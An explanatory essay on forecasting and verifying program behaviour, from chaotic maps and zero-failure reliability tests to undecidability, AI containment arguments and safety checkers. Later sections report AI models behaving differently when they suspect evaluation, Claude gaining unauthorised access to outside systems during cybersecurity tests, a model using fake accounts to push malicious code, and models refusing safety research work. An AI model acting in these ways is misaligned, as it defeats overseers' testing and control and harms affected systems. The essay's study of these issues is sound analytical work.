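A forecaster may know a program's rule exactly but its state only approximately, for instance because a sensor measured the state. Whether this matters depends on whether the program amplifies small errors. The instruction x := 4x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1, amplifies them about as fast as the chaotic loop in Ladkin and colleagues' example does when λ = 2.

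Starting from 0.3, the first three values are 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.9943. Starting from 0.300001, they are almost the same. After ten steps the two sequences are still close, at 0.0434 and 0.0430, but after twenty they are at 0.942 and 0.033.

The reason becomes clear if x is written as sin²θ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step simply doubles the angle θ, and any error in the angle doubles with it. Computers usually store fractional numbers with 53 bits of precision, which puts the initial error at around 2^−53. After 50 steps it has grown to about 2^−3, or one eighth, and two or three steps later the forecast is worthless. Better measurement helps very little, because each extra bit of precision, which halves the initial error, extends the forecast by a single step. To forecast a thousand steps ahead, someone would need to know the starting value to about a thousand bits.

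More generally, an error grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is the number of steps and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby states separate. This λ is unrelated to the constant in the earlier loop. For this instruction, λ is ln 2, about 0.69. When λ is negative, errors shrink and a rough measurement is good enough.

A forecaster who has the machine's exact 53 bits and copies its rounding avoids this problem. Without the exact bits, she can still make some forecasts. Over a long run, x typically spends about half its time below 0.5 and about a fifth below 0.1. It also always stays between 0 and 1, so she can rely on that constraint even if she can't predict a single value.

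### Forecasting how hard a computer is working

In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) tried to forecast how efficiently a computer would run real programs, based on the programs' past behaviour, rather than what answers the programs would give. They measured efficiency by the number of instructions the processor completed per clock cycle and by the cache miss rate, which is how often the processor failed to find data in its small, fast memory and had to fetch it from somewhere slower. A good forecast could save power, for example by letting the computer slow a processor that is about to spend half a second waiting for data.

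They recorded four programs. Two were tiny loops that repeatedly filled a table of numbers, one row by row and the other column by column. The other two, the compiler gcc and the speech recogniser sphinx3, were large programs from a standard benchmark set.

The forecasting method relied on Floris Takens's theorem that, under certain conditions, several past readings of a single quantity contain enough information to reconstruct how the whole system moves from state to state. The researchers therefore described each moment by a group of readings taken at fixed intervals. To forecast, they searched the record for the most similar earlier moment and predicted that whatever followed it would happen again. They held back the last 4,000 readings of each record, forecast them, and expressed the typical error as a share of the range of the readings.

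| Program | Error in cache miss rate | Error in instructions per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Column-by-column loop | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Row-by-row loop | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| gcc | 14.2% | 20.3% |
| sphinx3 | 20.3% | 36.7% |

For comparison, always guessing the middle of the range would give an error of about 29% if readings were spread evenly. The forecasts for the small loops were therefore very good, but the forecast of instructions per cycle for sphinx3 may have been no better than a constant guess.

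Chaos does not explain the difference. The column-by-column loop is three lines long and its cache misses are chaotic, yet it was the easiest of the four to forecast. Garland and colleagues conjectured that the complexity of the larger programs' behaviour had swamped the forecasting method, and they measured this complexity with permutation entropy. The calculation takes a few successive readings, say 9, 1 and 7, and notes only their order: the second is the smallest, then the third, then the first. It counts how often each possible order occurs in the whole record. If p is the share of one order, the entropy for groups of n readings is

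H = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over all the orders that occur. Dividing by log₂(n!), the largest possible value, gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the readings always come in the same order, and 1 means that every order is equally common, as in random noise.

With groups of six readings, the cache miss rates of the two loops scored 0.40 and 0.45, while those of gcc and sphinx3 both scored 0.98. The researchers suggest that records scoring below about 0.7 are highly predictable, and that the complexity of records scoring above about 0.97 may completely hide their determinism.

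Four programs are too few to establish these thresholds. The loops ran on one type of processor and the large programs on another, so the processor may account for part of the difference. The score also ranked the two large programs in the wrong order, since gcc scored slightly higher than sphinx3 but was easier to forecast. The researchers used only one simple forecasting method, so a better one might have found a pattern that theirs missed.

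Even a reliable score would describe only the behaviour in the record. A good pseudo-random generator should score close to 1, although someone with its code and starting number can predict its output exactly. A combination lock that has stayed shut through a million wrong guesses scores 0, but it will still open when someone enters the right digits.

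## Deciding how much a run of passed tests shows

Suppose the valve controller has passed every test. The engineer wants to get a number from that record, such as the chance that the controller will fail the next time the pressure is too high. Some engineers object that no such number exists. A bearing wears out at an unpredictable moment, but a deterministic program gets a given input right every time or wrong every time, so they conclude that there is nothing random for statistics to measure.

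Ladkin and colleagues wrote their paper to answer this objection. A fault is a mistake in the program, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that appears when an input triggers the fault. The program determines which inputs cause failures, but not how often those inputs arrive. Suppose a program mishandles only two inputs, and in real use one makes up 1 in 50,000 of the inputs it receives and the other 1 in 200,000. The program will then fail on about 1 input in 40,000. An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, and the same program can have a very different failure rate under another profile.

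Dice work the same way. If a robot hand throws a die in a sealed room, the laws of motion determine the result at the moment of release, and someone could calculate it from a film of the release. But anyone who knows only roughly how the hand throws should still treat each face as having a one in six chance.

The dispute continued in 2022, when Daniels and Tudor argued that this way of modelling software is flawed. Ladkin replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that their examples did not meet the conditions the model requires.

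### The zero-failure formula

Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) sets out those conditions with an urn model. Each time the program runs, someone adds a ball labelled with the input, white if the output was correct and black if it was wrong. After long use, the labels in the urn match the operational profile, and the share of black balls is the failure probability. Testing the program on a typical input is like drawing a ball at random, noting its colour, putting it back and stirring.

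Putting the ball back after each draw keeps the share of black balls the same. Similarly, each run of a program must start from the same state. The tester must also recognise every failure. In Ladkin's example, a blind person guesses the colours and so reports about half the balls as black even if all are white.

If the failure probability is p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses a small risk α and runs enough tests that a program with failure probability p would pass them all with probability no greater than α:

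(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

Suppose the engineer wants to show, at 99% confidence, that the controller wrongly opens the valve on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when the pressure is above the limit. Then p is 0.0001, α is 0.01, and she needs 46,050 such occasions without a failure. If she can simulate one a minute, the tests take 32 days. If she waits for them to happen in a real plant at a rate of one a week, the tests take about 880 years. If she decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, she needs about 66,400 tests.

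The 99% means that a controller failing 1 time in 10,000 would have had only a 1% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this controller has a 99% chance of being good enough.

She also has to choose carefully what to count as one test. If she counted each pair of readings, at ten pairs a second, she would reach 46,050 tests in 77 minutes. But a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 pairs would mean a failure about every 17 minutes.

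### A billion hours without a failure

For a system that runs continuously, engineers usually state a failure rate per hour. If the rate is λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so for confidence 1 − α the tester needs t ≥ −ln α / λ. To support a rate below one failure in 10^9 hours at 99% confidence, one machine would have to run for about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, without failing.

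The figure of 10^9 hours comes from civil aviation, where the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in that many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this limit is less extreme than it looks. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

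In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target failure probability of 10^−9 over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail on average once in 10^10 hours, so a tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They calculated that a test with acceptable risks of error would have to run until the third failure, which would take about 342 years with 10,000 copies. They concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up measuring whether a system meets the original one.

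Repairing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward still takes too long. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over successive repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures, it was 70 times that expected time.

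Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Voting improves reliability, but showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are.

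### What prior evidence and extra machines add

An engineer who trusts a program for other reasons can include that belief in the calculation. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t as

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe what the observer believed beforehand. For someone who starts with no relevant knowledge they use a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting 10^9 hours, it must already have run for 10^9 hours.

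A strong prior belief can raise these figures, but they then come almost entirely from the prior rather than the testing. With a = 1 and b = 1,000,000, the observer starts out believing that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. A thousand hours of perfect testing raises the million to only 1,001,000. She would need a good reason for her initial belief, and a developer's track record seldom provides one. If a method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%.

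Running many copies in parallel can supply more evidence. Ten thousand copies would accumulate 4.6 billion hours of operation in about 53 years. Makers of mass-market products can therefore learn about very low failure rates, though mostly after customers have begun to rely on the product. The hours count in full only if each copy receives its own sample of inputs and its owner reports any failure.

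In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier basic conclusion. Faster computers had let engineers simulate far more tests, but engineers then depended more on the simulator and on the program that judges the results. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no one can show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can feasibly gather.

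The method is practical at more modest levels. Ladkin (2015) reports in *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model* that engineers have used it for decades on the software that protects British nuclear power plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cited guidelines for that industry that prohibited assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so the plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Ashmore (2014) concluded in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all of them.

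### How the inference goes wrong

The formula doesn't show how reliable the controller is on inputs that the tests seldom include. Suppose cold starts make up 1% of the engineer's 46,050 tests but 20% of the occasions in a new plant. A controller that fails on 1% of cold starts and never otherwise would have an overall failure probability of 1 in 10,000 in the tests but 1 in 500 in the new plant. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* gives formulas for adjusting an estimate when the expected inputs change, but the engineer has to know how they have changed.

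Rare conditions are hard to include in tests. A participant in the same mailing-list discussion as Ladkin's *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model* described a fault that only once-a-century weather would trigger. Ten years of testing would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Running a thousand machines side by side might give millions of hours of operation, but that would not help much if they all had the same weather, because their tests would not be independent.

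Stored data can also make tests unrepresentative. If the valve controller counts hundredths of a second in a signed 32-bit integer, the count will overflow after about 249 days. Tests that restart the controller every morning satisfy Ladkin's condition that each run begin in the same state, but none runs long enough to reach the overflow. The engineer has to start some tests from states the controller would reach after months of running, or treat a whole year of readings as a single input.

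Ladkin says that once someone changes the software, the statistical assessment has to start again, so the 46,050 passes count only for the exact version the engineer tested. Even a one-line change that obviously removes a fault may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that more testing seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

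A tester who overlooks failures will also think the program better than it is. If she notices only half of them, she needs about 92,100 apparently clean tests, instead of 46,050, to support the same conclusion. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, had a related problem in 2026 when it searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

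The operational profile is irrelevant when an opponent chooses the inputs. If the controller mishandles one pair of readings in 18 billion billion, random tests will almost certainly never find it, and ordinary use probably won't either. But an attacker who knows the pair and can tamper with the sensors can supply it every time.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers test a language model on perhaps a few thousand prompts before its users send it billions. If a model passes 900 tests without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives 99% confidence only that its failure probability is at most about 1 in 196. A model failing at that rate would fail about 460 times in 90,000 uses.

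A model that makes random choices may answer a prompt safely once and dangerously the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, got more information from each test by estimating the probability that a prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour. They did this either from the model's scores for each token or by running the prompt many times. A prompt with a probability of 1% will usually pass a single test, but it is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

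They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumed that among the most dangerous prompts this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to make a forecast.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of e^(−8), or 0.03%, and the worst in 1,000 has e^(−4), or 1.8%. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If it keeps halving, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of e^(−2), or 14%, and the worst in 100,000 will have e^(−1), or 37%. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of largest and smallest values, justifies this extrapolation. The maxima of many different distributions approach one of three standard forms, one of which produces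 this straight line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

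Those experiments mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key word anywhere in them. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though the answers may not show what a model would do in a real task.

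This improves on counting passes because it can give warning of a failure before it happens. But the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, and the researchers drew the test and later prompts from the same source. They did not study what happens when users ask for new things or when attackers adapt to the model's answers.

Some researchers have since looked for rare behaviour in more realistic work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models the role of coding assistant in an AI laboratory and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to engage with the research. A refusal should not count as a passed test, because a model that does no work has no chance to sabotage it.

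### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same in tests as in use. The valve controller can't distinguish a test from real use unless its readings or stored data reveal the difference. A language model can often detect a test from details in the prompt, such as an implausible company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, its suspicion works like a hidden input that is nearly always present in the test but may be much rarer in use.

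Suppose a model passed 46,050 tests but considered in 96% of them that it might be under evaluation. Only the other 1,842 passes would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. By the formula, they support a failure probability below 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the full set. Even 1,842 may be too many, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

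A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, so the 96% figure alone does not show that the results were wrong. There is some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

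A model might behave well because it thinks someone is checking, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also take risks because it thinks the situation isn't real. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic and the institute have disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in another set of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated.

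Developers could measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without the details that give a test away. They could also draw their test prompts from past use or a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest for forecasting. Such prompts should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

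## Working out behaviour from the code

Suppose the manufacturer now gives the engineer the valve controller's code. She can run a copy and look at its state after every step, which gives exact answers, but only for the inputs she tries. She can also pass the code to an analyser, a program that reads other programs and reports what they might do on any input. Or she can try to prove mathematically that the controller never opens the valve when the pressure is above the limit.

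Many analysers track the range of values each variable can take. If x lies between 0 and 10, an analyser can work out that 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 21 without trying any value of x. But this method loses information. Given y := x − x, a simple analyser subtracts one range from the other and calculates that y lies between −10 and 10, although y is always 0. If the program opens the valve only when y is 5, the analyser will warn that the valve may open, which cannot happen. Better analysers give fewer false warnings, but no analyser that always finishes can avoid both false warnings and missed faults for every program. This follows from a theorem that Turing proved in 1936.

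### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to tell from a program's code and input whether the program will stop or run forever. Turing proved that no single procedure can do this for every program.

Suppose someone has written a procedure H that can. Given the code of a program p and an input i, H(p, i) always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". Anyone could then use H to write another program:

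D(p): if H(p, p) answers "stops", loop forever; otherwise, stop.

Suppose a procedure H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p, uses H to find out whether p would stop if given its own code as input, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H(D, D) returns "stops", and it stops if H(D, D) returns "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program.

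The proof shows that each proposed H fails on some program. A different procedure may get that program right, so the proof does not produce a program whose behaviour nobody can ever work out. If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it until it does, so the hard part is confirming that a program will run forever.

In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Examples include whether a program ever prints a certain word, whether two programs always give the same answers, and whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. Fred Cohen later used similar reasoning to show that no program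 can detect every computer virus.

A computer can easily answer questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines or contains any instruction that opens a valve. Sometimes the answer also settles a question about behaviour, because a program with no such instruction, and no way to change its own code, will never open the valve.

### A program that does harm only if another one stops

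*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It examines whether a containment system could reliably stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, from harming people. Such a system would need a procedure Harm(R, D) that takes a program R and its input D, always finishes, and returns "true" if and only if running R on D would harm people. The system would disable R if the answer was "true" and let it run otherwise.

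To show that Harm cannot exist, they describe a program with two lines, HaltHarm(T, I):

1. Run the program T on the input I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() stands for any operation that harms people and takes a finite time. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so line 1 does no harm. The program goes on to line 2 and harms people if T stops, but never reaches line 2 if T runs forever, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops.

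If we apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I), an answer of "true" would mean that T stops on I, and "false" would mean that it runs forever. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and every I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist, and neither can a containment system that needs it.

The argument is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to a system that must judge every program correctly before the program runs. A gate that let the program run and blocked HarmHumans() at line 2 would not need to know whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept an error rate above zero. But a checker that rejects every program it cannot show to be safe will never pass a harmful one, though it will also reject some harmless ones.

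### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply does not dispute the theorem, but points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers examine particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easy to check.

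Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by also assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They reasoned that people would want its help with problems as broad as epidemics and poverty. On this view, methods that work only for restricted classes of programs are of no use.

CSER objected that even a very capable AI could be designed not to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person could likewise carry out any program step by step with pencil and paper, but people have reasons for what they choose to work on.

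CSER's argument is stronger. A machine that can run any program can still be predictable, since someone who knows which program it will run may be able to say what it will do. But the premise is more realistic than it was in 2021, because AI systems now routinely write programs and run them. An engineer may then have to judge a program written less than a minute earlier, and she doesn't have time to study each one carefully.

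CSER also claimed that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Even without such effort, very small programs can be hard to predict in practice. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. With five states and two symbols, there are about 17 trillion possible tables. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine of this size that, started on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps and stops. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, people believed that about 40 other machines of this size would never stop, but nobody had proved it.

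In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. No five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. Running a five-state machine from a blank tape for that many steps therefore shows whether it will ever stop. For six states, the maximum is greater than 10^36,534. Proofs tailored to particular programs can settle how they behave, as CSER says, but finding them can take decades even when the whole program fits on a postcard.

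### Which rules a checker can confirm

Suppose an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) examined three rules the gatekeeper might enforce, asking for each whether finite, machine-checkable evidence could confirm every violation, or every case of compliance.

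| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

"Never open the safe" is a safety property, a requirement that something never happens. Given the number of steps after which a program opens the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm the violation by running the program for that long. Compliance is harder to confirm because of programs like HaltHarm, which work on a puzzle first and open the safe only if they solve it.

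"Eventually answer every customer" is a liveness property, a requirement that something eventually happens. Watching the program for a limited time can neither confirm nor refute it, because a program that has answered a thousand customers may ignore the next one, and a program that has kept a customer waiting for a year may still answer. The rule about secrets is hard to check for similar reasons. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and if one report is shorter than the other, the program may just be slow.

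Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that a given checker will not certify, provided the checker never certifies an unsafe one. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker accepted such evidence, it would be certifying a program that opens the safe, which is unsafe. So the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers, and each was only about 940 characters longer than the checker it defeated. A more sophisticated checker would therefore also fail on a program only slightly longer than itself.

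Another of Pérez-Acle's examples does not involve a checker. It uses Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes (for example, 8 = 3 + 5). The program goes through these even numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture was still unproved on 3 December 2026, according to Sina's *中国网友集结AI军团，正式挑战哥德巴赫猜想！* (2026), a Chinese news report. So nobody yet knows whether the program would ever open the safe.

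### What a time limit buys

Many systems limit how long a program may run. If the limit is T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox, where it can do no damage, and see whether it opens the safe. The question is then decidable, but Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some programs.

The proof uses the same trick as program D. For any checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Either verdict is wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to act on it. Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran each program for the whole limit was right. Another checker ran programs for half the limit, and the program written against it waited for the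 verdict and opened the safe two steps later.

Such programs are unusual, so Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule within a few steps. At length 24, a test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

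Short tests would be less reliable on useful software than these figures suggest. A random program rarely counts to a large number before doing something new, whereas the valve controller with the overflowing counter would run correctly for 249 days. Pérez-Acle also excluded programs whose long-term behaviour the analysis could not settle, and late violations are most likely to be among those.

Longer tests did not help with the rule about secrets. Tests of every length failed a small share of the programs that obeyed it, at most 0.37% in tests of 64 steps or more. These programs published the same endless report for both secrets, but at different speeds, so the two reports never matched when the test ended.

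A checker can avoid these limits if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. The Linux kernel, for example, accepts certain extension programs only if its verifier can show that they are safe. A cruder check rejects more safe programs. One crude check accepts only programs that contain no forbidden operation anywhere. Applied to all possible machines of a very simple kind, it would accept 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

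Pérez-Acle also suggests writing rules that a program can satisfy by doing something observable. For example, a rule might require a program to publish a signed record before it acts. A checker can confirm that the record was published, and nothing the program does later can undo that, but the record doesn't make the action safe.

### Finite memory and programs that always stop

Turing's proof assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If a deterministic program receives no further input and returns to an earlier configuration, it will repeat the same steps forever. So after 2^m steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself, and if it has not opened the safe by then, it never will. The question is therefore decidable on such a computer.

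Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits must take on the order of 2^m steps on some of them. That number is eight for three bits and about 10^2,466 for one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits.

Finite memory can also change the answer. If the Goldbach program stores its number in 64 bits, it can count only to about 1.8 × 10^19, and people have already checked more than a fifth of that range. After the largest even number, the count may wrap round to 0. Zero is not the sum of two primes, so the program would then open the safe even if Goldbach's conjecture is true. At a billion even numbers a second, it would reach that point after about 292 years.

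*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposed building AI systems so that they always stop. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could run it on all 2^L possible inputs. Whether the network behaves as intended is therefore decidable, provided someone can write a program to judge the outputs.

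As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, trying every input is not practical. A prompt of 100 characters, at eight bits each, can take about 10^241 forms. They would prefer to start with components that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. If a program receives no further input, a computer with about twice the memory can check it, rather than the much larger one they say is needed. For a program using m bits of memory, counting up to 2^m steps takes only m more bits, although the check will not finish in any reasonable time.

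A system that always stops can be part of one that does not. In an earlier version of the paper *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) discussed agents that run a language model repeatedly until it produces a final output, which it may never do. They proposed a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They gave 2^80 as an example of a manageable limit, but reaching it would take about 38,000 years at a trillion steps a second. They added that forcing a system to stop only makes its behaviour possible to check in principle, and does not make it behave well.

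Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this does not go far enough. Checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, though it may be hopelessly slow. Chess has around 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to work through. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that checking whether a rule holds on finite systems of every possible size is undecidable. If a program stops, a finite table can record its whole run, so deciding whether such a table exists, of any size, amounts to deciding whether the program stops.

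Both papers can be right, because they concern different guarantees. An engineer with one controller and a known amount of memory does not need a result about systems of every size. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such a result is needed for a general AI, because it may rewrite itself into something larger. Gumbau Mezquita's paper proves that, for certain methods of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will survive the next rewrite. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

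That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem applies only to methods of rewriting that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It does not apply to a safe system that accepts a new version only with a checked proof that the rule still holds. Such a system can keep changing, but it would have to reject some good versions because nobody could prove them safe.

### Predicting without a shortcut

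Even when a question about a program is decidable, running the program may be the quickest way to answer it. A loop that adds 3 to x a million times has a shortcut, which is to add 3,000,000. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes have no shortcut, and called them computationally irreducible. His main examples were cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour in the next row depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Finding the millionth row of an irreducible automaton requires computing all the rows before it.

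*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave irreducibly. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a person who could predict every decision of a smarter system could make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart. But these arguments concern exact predictions of everything a system does. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and cites evidence that coarser predictions can succeed.

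That evidence comes from Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who divided the cells of an automaton into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell. In many cases they found a simpler rule for the new cells that tracked the original automaton's large-scale pattern over time and ignored the details. This worked even for an automaton that can carry out any computation. They could not do it for every automaton, and the coarse pattern is useful only if it contains what the forecaster wants to know. The engineer has a more modest aim than either, since she needs to know only that the controller never opens the valve at too high a pressure.

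### Proving the valve rule

To prove that fact, she writes down what must be true before the code runs (the precondition), the code, and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition). In the simplest controller, p is the pressure reading and the code is a single line. The rule has to hold for every reading, so the precondition allows any p:

{any p} if p ≤ limit then valve := open else valve := shut {valve = shut or p ≤ limit}

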